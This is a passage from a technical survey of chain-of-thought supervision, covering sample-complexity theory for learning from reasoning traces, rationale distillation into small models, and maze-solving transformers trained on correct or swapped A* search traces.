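where h ranges over all the rules whose answers differ from those of h\* on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and the logarithm is natural. If every such rule nearly always gives itself away through its trace, I(ε) is large. If some bad rule almost always agrees with h\* on both, it is small. It is never below ε, because a rule with wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs disagrees with h\* at least that often.

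For a finite class H, the bound on the number of examples follows in a few lines. The learner picks any rule that matches all m training examples, traces included. Consider one bad rule h, with an answer error above ε. The probability that it matches one random example is at most e^(−I(ε)), by the definition of I(ε). The examples are independent, so the probability that it matches all m of them is at most e^(−m·I(ε)). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)). This is no more than δ as soon as

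m ≥ (log |H| + log 1/δ) / I(ε).

Suppose there are a million rules and the target is an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Then log |H| is 13.8, log 1/δ is 3.0, and the numerator is 16.8. The table shows how many examples are enough, depending on how often the bad rule that is hardest to detect differs from the true rule.

| What the learner compares | Inputs on which that rule differs | Information | Examples that suffice |
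| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 1% | 0.010 | about 1,680 |
| Answers and traces | 10% | 0.105 | 160 |
| Answers and traces | 50% | 0.693 | 25 |
| Answers and traces | 90% | 2.303 | 8 |

If every bad rule's trace differs from the correct trace on half the inputs, each new example eliminates about half of the remaining bad rules. Starting from a million bad rules, the expected number left after 25 examples is 0.03.

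These figures are upper bounds, so the comparison might reflect a loose bound for answers rather than a real saving. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability that some bad rule still fits everything the learner has seen is at least δ. In the example, a learner given only answers therefore needs at least about 300 examples, twelve times the 25 that suffice with traces. This saving differs from the one Vapnik's oracle teacher offered, because the class here contains a perfect rule and so even the answer-only learner already has the fast 1/n rate.

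One weakness of the measure is that it depends entirely on the worst rule. If we add one rule to the million, and it copies the true traces perfectly but gives wrong answers on just over 1% of inputs, the information drops back to 0.010 and the formula again gives 1,680 examples. But only the added rule is that hard to exclude, and about 300 examples are enough to exclude it and all the others. A low I(ε) therefore doesn't prove that traces are nearly useless for a particular class.

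Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on finite automata. An automaton reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed set of states according to a table. It accepts the string if it ends in a particular state. The trace is the sequence of states it visits, and the answer is whether it accepts. The trace of a ten-letter string therefore reveals up to ten entries of the table, while the answer is only a yes or no. For strings of this length, the theory predicted that the learner would need about 600 times fewer examples with traces to reach zero error. Over 500 trials for each size of training set, the measured reduction was between 100 and 1,000 times.

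The predicted gain rose steeply with the length of the string, because a longer run visits more of the table. A learner that saw only the first few states of each trace still got most of the information, and later states added less and less.

A second simulation showed a much smaller gain. Each new bit depends on a weighted sum of the previous eight, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and the answer is the sixteenth new bit. There are only 6,561 such rules, and every incorrect rule gives the wrong answer on at least about 5% of inputs. The theory predicted a sixfold saving in examples, and the simulation showed about a fivefold saving. This suggests that the gain in the automaton experiment was so large partly because its yes-or-no answers give little information about the rule.

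### Traces that bring no gain, or do harm

Altabaa and colleagues describe a class of rules in which traces are useless. Each rule has two unrelated parts, one that writes the trace and one that gives the answer, and the class contains every combination of the two. For any bad way of computing answers, the class therefore contains a rule that pairs it with perfect traces. Only its answers can show that this rule is wrong, so the CoT information is exactly what the answers alone would provide. In the bakery problem, the trace part might be the choice between "rolls left" and "remaining rolls". A learner could master this choice of words without ruling out any wrong way to do the sum, which makes such traces the theoretical counterpart of an imitation target.

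At the opposite extreme, where each trace spells out the whole rule, the CoT information is infinite and one example is enough. Real traces lie in between, and how many examples they save depends on whether a mistaken method would have produced a different text.

Traces can also do harm, but only if no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Suppose every rule writes "24 − 9" where the training traces have "24 rolls minus 9 rolls". The class contains a rule with perfect arithmetic, but its traces never match. If the learner picks the rule that gets the trace or answer wrong on the fewest examples, all the rules tie, because each gets the trace wrong on every example. The learner might return any of them, however much data it has. If it trained on the answers alone, it would find the rule with perfect arithmetic at the usual rate.

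To cover such cases, Altabaa and colleagues replace I(ε) with a measure of how much worse a rule must fit the traces and answers together when its answers are at least ε worse than the best available. The number of examples in their bound grows with one over the square of this measure, so the bound is infinite in the example, where the measure is zero. They suggest that future methods balance the two kinds of error so that the learner doesn't try to fit traces it cannot reproduce.

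This harm depends on counting each record as either right or wrong, with no partial credit. In fine-tuning, the answer has its own term in the loss, so good arithmetic still lowers the total loss. This may partly explain why mismatched traces did so little damage in the maze experiments. The theorem is a reason to be wary of traces that the student cannot learn to write, but it doesn't predict how badly a given network would do.

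### When the tokens are random

All the rules so far produce the same chain every time, but language models usually sample each token from a distribution. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, extend the theory to random chains of M binary tokens. The learner must estimate the probability that the last token is 1, and ε now measures the divergence between the true probability and the estimate.

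Randomness makes a trace less informative. In the earlier model, each token showed exactly what the rule does on the string before it. With randomness, each token is only a single draw from an unknown distribution, and small errors in the step probabilities can add up along the chain. The general guarantee for learning from traces at accuracy ε therefore requires enough examples to learn a single step at the stricter accuracy ε/M.

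The same paper limits how much a learner can lose by having only the answers. At a confidence of two thirds,

examples needed from answers at accuracy ε ≤ C · (M/ε) · (1 + examples needed from traces at accuracy cε),

where C and c are constants that hold for every class. For chains of 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the factor M/ε is 10,000. Some classes really do lose this much, up to a constant, so nobody can improve the bound in general.

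No bound of this kind holds without the constant c. If both learners must reach exactly the same accuracy, the ratio between the numbers of examples they need can exceed M/ε by any factor. But Doron-Arad and colleagues had to build the classes that show this around one particular accuracy, and they present them as worst cases, not typical behaviour. For finite classes, both kinds of learner can reach an expected error of log(|F| + 1)/n from n examples, so the large ratios don't contradict the earlier model's reassuring result for finite classes.

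The gap is moderate for a more natural class, in which a logistic function converts a weighted sum of the last d tokens into the probability that the next token is 1. For chains of d² tokens, the learner needs roughly d/ε examples with traces and d²/ε with only answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is 50, traces therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of about 50. The difference in computing time is larger. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class from traces, but none can learn it from answers alone if parities are hard to learn from noisy data, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

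### Continuing beyond the traces in the training data

All these theorems use chains of the same length in training and at test. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies what happens when a model has to continue beyond the length it was trained on. The task in each problem is to use L noisy examples to estimate the weights that relate D features to an outcome. The trace is K steps of gradient descent, which starts from an estimate of zero and adjusts it at each step to fit the examples better. A one-layer attention model learns to produce the next estimate from the examples and the current estimate. At test time, it applies this learned update repeatedly to a new problem, continuing past step K.

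In the simplified, exactly solvable version, training only has to determine one D × D matrix, where D is the number of features. The first step of each trace gives no information about the matrix, because the estimate is still zero, and each later step gives D equations. M problems with K-step traces therefore give M(K − 1)D equations for D² unknowns, so the model can recover gradient descent once M(K − 1) is greater than D, provided that each problem has more examples than features. It then follows the correct procedure for any number of steps. With 100 features, two-step traces would need more than 100 problems, and six-step traces more than 20. Longer traces can make up for fewer problems, but only if their steps differ enough to give new equations.

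If each problem has fewer examples than features, the requirement rises to M(K − 1) > D²/L. With 100 features and 50 examples, six-step traces would need more than 40 problems. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without duplicates, which cannot show whether the procedure should keep or remove them.

Below the threshold, errors may stay bounded or grow in one of two ways. In some cases the model adds the same error at every step and never corrects it, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. In others, each step also multiplies the existing error. If the multiplier is 1.05, the total error after 10 steps is about 13 times that of the first step, compared with 10 times without the multiplier. After 100 steps it is about 2,600 times, compared with 100. A test only slightly longer than the training traces could easily fail to show the difference.

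When examples are scarce, adding traces can increase a model's errors before reducing them. With very few traces, the errors accumulate. With more, the model starts to use its current estimate but does so wrongly, and the errors multiply. With still more, the errors stay bounded, and eventually the model recovers gradient descent. Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar worsening at intermediate amounts of trace in two less restricted attention models, which they trained on two-step traces with 32 features and 24 examples per problem. They varied the amount of trace and compared the results with exact gradient descent. None of their models learned from answers alone, so the study is evidence about how much trace a model needs once it learns this way, not about whether traces beat answers.

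### Gaps between the theorems and real training

Most of the theorems assume a learner that can find a rule to fit all its data. In the automaton simulation, Altabaa and colleagues built the full set of rules that fitted the examples and drew one at random. Nobody can do this for a neural network, whose weights change gradually during training and may never reach a rule that fits. In their bagging paper, Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that transformers learn to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s when they train on intermediate steps, and work showing that next-token training can fail on simple planning tasks. They also cite a proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that, in reinforcement learning, scoring only outcomes is statistically no harder than scoring the steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice, but the result is a reason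 not to assume that traces save as many examples in reinforcement learning as they do in this section's theorems.

The finite-class bound also treats all the rules as equally plausible, whereas a pretrained model is much more likely to learn some rules than others. If the learner gives the true rule a weight p before training, and always chooses the highest-weighted rule that fits the examples, a small change to the proof replaces log |H| with log 1/p. Raising p from one in a million to one in a hundred would cut the number of examples needed in the earlier case from 1,680 to about 760 with answers and from 25 to 11 with traces. The ratio hardly changes, but the number of examples saved falls by more than half. Real pretraining may also change the ratio, since a model that has already learned a method might need traces only to learn when to use it.

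Distribution shift is a more serious gap for anyone who hopes that traces teach a general method. Altabaa and colleagues define a version of CoT information with separate training and test distributions, but traces can help exclude a bad rule only if it produces different traces from the correct rule on the training inputs. The school problems that always ask about the last quantity fail this condition. A rule that always computes to the end produces the correct traces on all of them, so no number of these traces can exclude it.

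The theorems don't address faithfulness. In Joshi and colleagues' setup, the rule reads the prompt together with its own trace, but it can ignore the trace and work out the last token from the prompt. In Altabaa and colleagues' setup, the trace and the answer are just two outputs. The model that copied from the packing slip would meet the guarantee as well as one that had done the sum.

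## Rationales as a second output of a small language model

A developer can train a small model to produce both an answer and a short rationale for it, then use the model only for answers. As in Vapnik's framework, the rationale is available only in training. It can affect the answer only through the weights that the two outputs share. Learning to write rationales may improve the answers if it changes how the model represents questions; otherwise, the model only learns to imitate the rationales.

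### e-SNLI: human explanations

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to explain the labels on 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each label marks whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

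In their predict-then-explain design, a recurrent network turns the two sentences into a vector and a classifier picks a label from it. A decoder then writes an explanation from the vector and the label. Training minimises

α · label loss + (1 − α) · explanation loss,

where α = 0.6 gave the best label accuracy on validation data. Over five runs, the network labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same network trained without explanations. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.25 points, so the explanations made no measurable difference. The network had not learned to explain well either. When Camburu and colleagues graded a sample in which the label was right, only about 35% of the explanations were correct.

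In the explain-then-predict design, one network writes an explanation and a second network picks the label from that explanation alone. The better of two versions gave correct explanations 64% of the time, but its label accuracy was only 81.7%. The second network picked the right label 96.8% of the time when given human explanations, so most of the errors came from the explanations that the first network wrote.

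Training with explanations showed a small sign of a wider benefit when Camburu and colleagues reused the trained sentence encoders on ten other language tasks. The encoder trained with explanations did significantly better than the label-only one on four tasks and worse on one. A control encoder that had learned to reproduce its input sentences did worse on six and better on two, so practice at generating text doesn't alone explain the benefit. On two other inference datasets, however, training with explanations improved label accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

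### Distilling Step-by-Step: two tasks for one model

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, reported much larger gains. They prompted PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to write rationales for training questions, and then trained T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. A prefix on each question tells the student whether to produce the label or the rationale. The loss is

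L = L_label + λ · L_rationale,

where λ sets the weight of the rationale task. For the bakery problem, L_label would be the usual fine-tuning loss on "15", and L_rationale the usual loss on the worked steps. The student predicts each of them from the question alone, so it can answer without writing the steps first.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 220-million-parameter student after training on each full dataset with human labels. ANLI consists of difficult sentence pairs, CommonsenseQA of everyday questions, and SVAMP of arithmetic word problems. The last column shows how much of the data the two-task student needed to beat a label-only student trained on all of it.

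| Dataset (training examples) | Labels only | Rationale, then label, as one output | Two tasks, 20B teacher | Two tasks, 540B teacher | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI (549,367) | 88.38 | 88.88 | 89.12 | 89.51 | 12.5% |
| ANLI (16,946) | 43.58 | 43.50 | 48.15 | 49.58 | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA (8,766) | 62.19 | 61.37 | 63.25 | 63.29 | 75% |
| SVAMP (720) | 62.63 | 63.00 | 63.00 | 65.50 | 80% |

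The two-task students also beat PaLM, using a 220-million-parameter model on e-SNLI, a 770-million-parameter model on ANLI and SVAMP, and an 11-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. On ANLI, the two-task student needed only 80% of the training data to beat PaLM, while a label-only student of the same size did not, even with all of it. But PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt, so some of this advantage comes from specialised training rather than from rationales.

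The data savings count labelled examples, not the compute needed for PaLM to write a rationale for each example and for the student to process it. Hsieh and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal compute. They also did not train a student on meaningless or mismatched rationales, so their results show that adding the rationale task helped, but not what about the rationales helped.

### Why explanations helped in one study and not the other

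Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, reviewed earlier work and found no case where learning to write natural-language explanations had improved task accuracy. They distinguish three uses of an explanation: as a target that the model learns to write, as an input, or as a prior, which restricts or favours certain rules before the model is trained on the labels. In any of these roles, an explanation may be useless if the model has already learned the information in it or can infer it from the question.

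They built an artificial task to study this. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the model must decide whether one particular number appears more often than another. The first two integers determine which numbers to compare. For example, a sequence that begins with 962 and 1 requires comparing how often 80 and 40 appear. The explanation lists the relevant numbers for the first integer, which acts as a code. Without it, the model must infer the rule for each of 500 codes from about ten labelled sequences per code. Models that could retrieve explanations from the training set as input scored above 95%, while models without explanations scored below 65%. With enough examples per code, a model could learn the rules from the labels and would not need the explanations.

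This explains part of the difference between the two studies. Explanations in e-SNLI often state common knowledge, such as that a woman is a person, and a model has plenty of opportunity to learn this from half a million labels. Hsieh and colleagues gained only 1.1 points on the full dataset, and rationales helped more when labels were scarce. On ANLI, the student trained only on labels was right just 44% of the time on a three-way choice, so it had more left to learn, and adding rationales raised accuracy by 6 points. But the gains on the two smallest datasets were smaller than on ANLI, so scarce labels cannot be the whole explanation. Camburu and colleagues also used an older kind of network, which mostly failed to write correct explanations and may have learned too little from its training explanations to improve its labels.

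Hase and Bansal found that looking up explanations did not improve accuracy on e-SNLI or two other human-written datasets. The artificial task shows that explanations can supply missing information, but most human explanations are less complete and harder to reuse than a list of the numbers to compare.

### Putting the answer first

In Hsieh and colleagues' table, writing the rationale before the label in a single output did slightly worse than labels alone on two of the four datasets. Training the model to produce them as separate tasks avoids this, as does putting the label first in a single output, since the developer can stop the model after the label. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compared the two orders with three small student models and three question-answering datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy was 64.9%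 with labels only, 69.9% with the rationale first, and 73.2% with the label first.

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found a larger effect of order. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict from health records whether a person would receive a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. Their measure is the probability that the model ranks a random future patient above a random control, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 504 configurations, label-only models averaged 0.734 and models that wrote a free-form rationale first averaged 0.604. A separate experiment placed the same rationales after the label:

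| Model | Labels only | Rationale first | Label first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The damage probably occurred because the model that wrote the rationales had already seen the correct label. In training, the student can often infer the label from the rationale, much as Camburu and colleagues' second network could from human explanations. At test time, the student must write the rationale without knowing the label, and then relies on what it wrote. The quality of the rationales doesn't explain the damage, since a clinical expert rated them highly and worked examples with rationales in the prompt improved predictions without any training. The small advantage of label-first training over labels alone is less certain, because the test set had only 853 people and labels alone did better for Qwen3-8B on a second measure,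 which focuses on the positive cases.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that a model for detecting harmful image-and-text posts scored at least 10 points lower on the main dataset when it was also trained to imitate rationales. One post combined a printer with the phrase "look like a million bucks". The model's rationale was fluent and mentioned both the printer and the phrase, but it interpreted them as financial empowerment, missed the reference to counterfeiting, and called the post benign.

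Writing the rationale first helps when the intermediate steps make the answer easier to compute. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that it lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets. The rationales for the mathematics datasets are closer to full worked solutions than to short explanations of a label.

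When a model gives its answer first, the rationale that follows cannot have contributed to that answer. It could still describe faithfully how the model reached the answer, but the student is trained to reproduce somebody else's explanation, and the loss does not measure whether that explanation matches the student's own computation. Training that pairs explanations only with correct labels also differs from actual use, where the model will have to explain its mistakes too. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) therefore gradually replaces the correct label in the explanation prompt with the model's own prediction. This is meant to make the explanation agree with the answer, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

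### Content, regularisation or a better teacher?

In recent work, training on rationales that the model need not write at test time has often produced small gains. *From Detection to Understanding* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of question about traffic anomalies. When the model answered directly, training with reasoning raised its average score from 52.9% to 53.9%. Writing out its reasoning at test time added another half point. In *Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (2026), removing the rationales from distillation lowered accuracy by about 1%.

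Even a real gain may not come from the rationale's reasoning. The extra text could act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training labels too closely. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words within each rationale. When the label came before the rationale, accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 72.0%, which kept about six-sevenths of the gain over training on labels alone. When the rationale came first, shuffling reduced accuracy to 33%, far below that of students trained only on labels.

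Coherent reasoning was therefore unnecessary when the label came first, but the scrambled rationales still contained meaningful words. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the scrambled rationale includes "strength", "bodybuilders" and the correct answer, B. Wadhwa and colleagues also kept only the words that most influenced the label in a model trained to write rationales, and these worked slightly better than the full text. Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older model of word similarity, brought no gain. To test whether extra computation would help, they put meaningless placeholder tokens before the label. Adding about 11 of these helped GPT-2, but never as much as rationales did.

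Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, varied the text more systematically. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural conversations sound, and replaced the explanations with various kinds of random words. The table shows squared errors averaged over seven test sets, after one pass through the training data.

| Text added to the rating | Error, in thousandths | Share of the full gain |
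| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 16.8 | 20% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 15.4 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 15.0 | 53% |
| The real explanation | 12.4 | 100% |

On these figures, about a fifth of the gain could come from regularisation by arbitrary text. The subject's vocabulary accounts for another quarter, and nearly half depends on the real explanation. The models trained without explanations also began to overfit after the first pass, while those trained with explanations remained stable, which is what regularisation would produce. These proportions may well differ on other tasks.

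In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one output head for the label and another for the rationale, then switched off the rationale head after training. They also tried swapping rationales between questions. On seven language-understanding tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 87.5 with matching rationales, 86.0 without rationales, and 82.5 with mismatched ones. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.6, 78.4 and 65.1 respectively. They conclude that the match between question and rationale matters, not just the additional text.

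The averages overstate how widespread the harm from mismatched rationales was. Nearly all of the 8-billion-parameter model's loss came from one of the seven tasks, CB, and two-thirds of the smaller model's loss came from a near-total collapse on another, MultiRC. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The experiment is fair evidence that unrelated rationales don't produce the gain, but weaker evidence that they usually do harm.

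If the content of rationales matters, the gain may still come from the teacher's knowledge rather than from explanation itself. In generalised distillation the teacher passes on its probabilities, whereas a rationale can also pass on facts, such as that strength helps in throwing a baseball. Hsieh and colleagues compared two teachers and found mixed evidence. With the same human labels, rationales from the 20-billion-parameter teacher gave three-quarters of the larger teacher's gain on ANLI but only about an eighth on SVAMP. However, the SVAMP test set has only 200 problems, so a difference of a few points reflects only a few problems.

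The student doesn't always need a teacher that is better at the task. Xu and colleagues' two 8-billion-parameter students both scored higher on average than their teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no task-specific training. In medical triage, Hasan and colleagues' method worked with rationales from nurses as well as from a language model. But a teacher with a lower average score can still have knowledge that its student lacks, and Hsieh, Wadhwa, Xu and their colleagues all used teachers larger than their students. Training a student on its own rationales would help separate the benefit of explaining from the benefit of the teacher's knowledge.

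## Mazes solved after training on the wrong traces

A search algorithm is a simpler source of traces than a larger language model, because it has no world knowledge to pass on and a program can check every line it writes. Valmeekam and colleagues used such traces to test whether the steps have to be about the problem being solved. They trained transformers to solve mazes, giving them the correct search trace for each maze, the trace for a different maze, or no trace. The models started from random weights, so they could not have learned a way of reasoning from earlier text.

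### A search that a program can check

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of cells, each either free or a wall. The model reads the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, and has to write a path. A path counts as correct if it moves only between neighbouring free cells and ends at the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

The traces come from A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. For each cell, it records g, the number of moves from the start, and h, the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A\* takes the open cell with the lowest g + h, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It repeats this until it closes the goal.

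Take a 3 by 3 grid with a wall in the centre, at (1, 1). The start is in the middle of the bottom row, at (1, 0), and the goal is in the top right corner, at (2, 2). After closing the start, A\* writes these lines:

| Trace line | Meaning | g + h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| create 0 0 c1 c4 | Add the cell left of the start, 1 move from the start and 4 from the goal | 5 |
| create 2 0 c1 c2 | Add the cell right of the start | 3 |
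| close 2 0 c1 c2 | Explore the right-hand cell, which has the lower total | 3 |
| create 2 1 c2 c1 | Add the cell above it | 3 |

The search then closes (2, 1), creates the goal and closes it, without ever exploring (0, 0).

The checking program replays each trace. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never closes the goal. It also rejects a trace that it cannot read as a series of such lines, or whose search found a different path from the one in the model's answer. It does not check that the search is optimal, so a trace that explored (0, 0) first would still be valid.

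The models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. One training set contains 500,000 Wilson mazes, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Another contains 500,000 cave-style mazes, with walls scattered over 30% to 50% of the grid. The tests add three other kinds of maze. Two of them, generated by Kruskal's algorithm and a depth-first method, also have no loops. The third kind, Drunkard mazes, are open caves dug out by a random walk.

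### Swapped traces did as well as correct ones

Valmeekam and colleagues made the swapped training sets by shuffling the traces among the mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path, but the trace before that path came from a search of a different maze, usually with a different start and goal. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind that the models solved.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Cave-style | Valid traces among solved mazes |
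| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92–98% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Cave-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 81–93% |
| Cave-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 | 0% |

On Wilson mazes, training on correct traces raised the share solved from 10.0% to 79.9%, and training on swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 3.4-point difference is too small to show that swapped traces are better. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the cave-style model on correct traces, starting from different weights, its score on cave-style mazes changed from 56.2% to 64.9%. But swapped traces did no worse than correct ones, even though none of the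 traces the swapped model wrote were valid for their mazes.

The cave-style models differ by much more. On Drunkard mazes, the model trained on correct traces solved 62.1% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%. With different starting weights, the scores were 66.3% and 87.8%, and a different shuffle of the traces gave 92.5%. The advantage of swapped traces is therefore real, though its size varies. No cave-style model was trained on solutions only, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mazes a model could have solved without traces.

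On Wilson mazes, the solutions-only model trained on as many mazes as the other two models but on far less text, because a trace can add thousands of tokens to an example.

### Whether the model had learned to search

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether training on correct traces had taught the model to run A\*, as the high validity on Wilson mazes might suggest. They used a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose searches took between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in the same range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes whose searches took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces. A correct implementation of A\* works at any length. But these mazes need longer traces than any the model was trained on, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a harder search from the effect of a longer text.

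A test on easy mazes avoids that problem. The researchers took a model trained on Wilson mazes and gave it 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, so that A\* would hardly have to search. The model solved five. On many of the grids, it kept writing trace lines until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

Reinforcement learning then improved the answers more than the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further on 10,000 new mazes, using the same group-relative method as in the bakery example. The cave-style model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on cave-style mazes, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Most of that fall comes from newly solved mazes. The share of all mazes solved with a valid trace fell from 46% to 39%, while the share solved with an invalid trace rose from 11% to 50%. The Wilson model improved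 from 79.9% to 89.6% on Wilson mazes, and its traces stayed about 98% valid. Both swapped models also improved, to 98.5% on cave-style mazes and 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but still never wrote a valid trace.

### Why unrelated traces might help

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze it is paired with. Altabaa and colleagues' result on traces unrelated to the answer implies that swapped traces should not reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The gain presumably came from something else, such as how the network trains or how much it can compute before it answers.

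Any trace, even an irrelevant one, gives the model extra computation before its answer. To test whether this computation helps, researchers have used filler tokens such as rows of dots. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced a language model's traces with dots and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained transformers to use dots to solve two algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when answering immediately, but the models learned this only from specific, dense supervision.

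Some recent large models benefit without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put meaningless filler tokens between the question and the answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They could read intermediate results from the activations at the filler tokens. Copying those activations from one problem into another changed the answer about a third of the time, so the model was using them.

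Extra computation could therefore account for some of the maze result, but a model doesn't automatically learn to use it. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied latent reasoning, in which the steps before the answer are vectors of numbers instead of words. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and supervised only the answer. When trained with the latent steps, it solved 33.8% of 1,319 test problems, compared with 33.0% when trained without them, a difference of 11 problems. When trained on written traces, it solved 60.2%.

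GPT-2, a smaller model, showed the same pattern. It scored 18.3% with unsupervised latent steps, 18.7% with answers alone and 43.1% with written traces. Most of the training signal from the answer reached only the first latent step. When Chen and colleagues replaced written steps with latent ones in stages, GPT-2 reached 31.2%, because it had learned to use the latent steps once something other than the answer supervised them.

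Swapped traces are an intermediate case because every token is a training target, as in a written trace, but none depends on the maze. The latent-reasoning study shows that room for extra computation isn't enough, but leaves open whether supervision on unrelated text can teach a network to use it. Training a maze model on equally long rows of dots would help to settle this, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not do so.

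They favour consistency as an explanation because of what happened when they swapped only some of the traces. In a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when the traces were all correct or all swapped, so accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of swapped traces grew, while the validity of the traces steadily declined. If the model needed correct traces, accuracy should have kept falling too.

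Another possible cause of the curve is that a model trained on a mixture has to learn two ways of writing a trace, with fewer examples of each and nothing in the maze to indicate which one comes next. But consistency doesn't explain why a consistent but irrelevant trace is so much better than none. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace works as a learned addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely. This describes the result reasonably well, but it doesn't identify what the addition does.

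Regularisation accounted for some of the gain from random words in Shah and colleagues' experiment, but its role here is harder to judge. Comparing the solutions-only model's scores on training mazes and new ones would show whether it had merely memorised the training mazes.

A swapped trace also contains more information than a row of dots. It is a correct search of another maze on the same kind of grid, so it shows which cells are neighbours and how distances change from one cell to the next. A model trained only on solutions has to learn this from the paths. This difference seems likely to explain part of the gain over training on solutions alone, and training on traces with scrambled coordinates would test that.

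None of this explains why swapped traces did better than correct ones on caves. The most plausible reason is that A\* is hard to imitate. To write the next "close" line, the model has to find the lowest total among all the open cells, which may be scattered over thousands of earlier tokens. A model that has learned to take its path from the trace will get the path wrong if it makes a mistake in the search. A model trained on swapped traces has to find the path from the maze itself, so mistakes in the trace matter less.

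The errors fit this account. Across all test mazes, 31% of the traces from the cave-style model trained on correct traces were not readable as trace lines, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. That 27-point difference is larger than the 17-point difference in the average share of mazes solved.

Correct traces can also differ in how easily a model learns them. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small transformers on correct traces to find shortest paths through layered networks. Some traces explored the network layer by layer, which takes the fewest steps, and others followed one route as far as it went before backtracking. With the same number of training tokens, the backtracking traces led to better results on new networks, although they were about 75% longer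 and the model saw about a third fewer networks.

Trace length did not explain the difference. Traces that explored in random order were longer than the layer-by-layer ones but gave the worst results, and padding the efficient traces with repeated steps did not help. The models trained on backtracking traces were the most confident about each next token, which suggests that this order was easier to learn. A\* may therefore have been an unlucky choice for the maze experiment, and comparing swapped traces with correct depth-first ones might have given a different result.

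The benefit of swapped traces also depends on the task. When Puduppully and colleagues tested models on school mathematics, those trained on swapped traces answered 81.7% of ordinary problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for those trained without traces.

### Pretrained models

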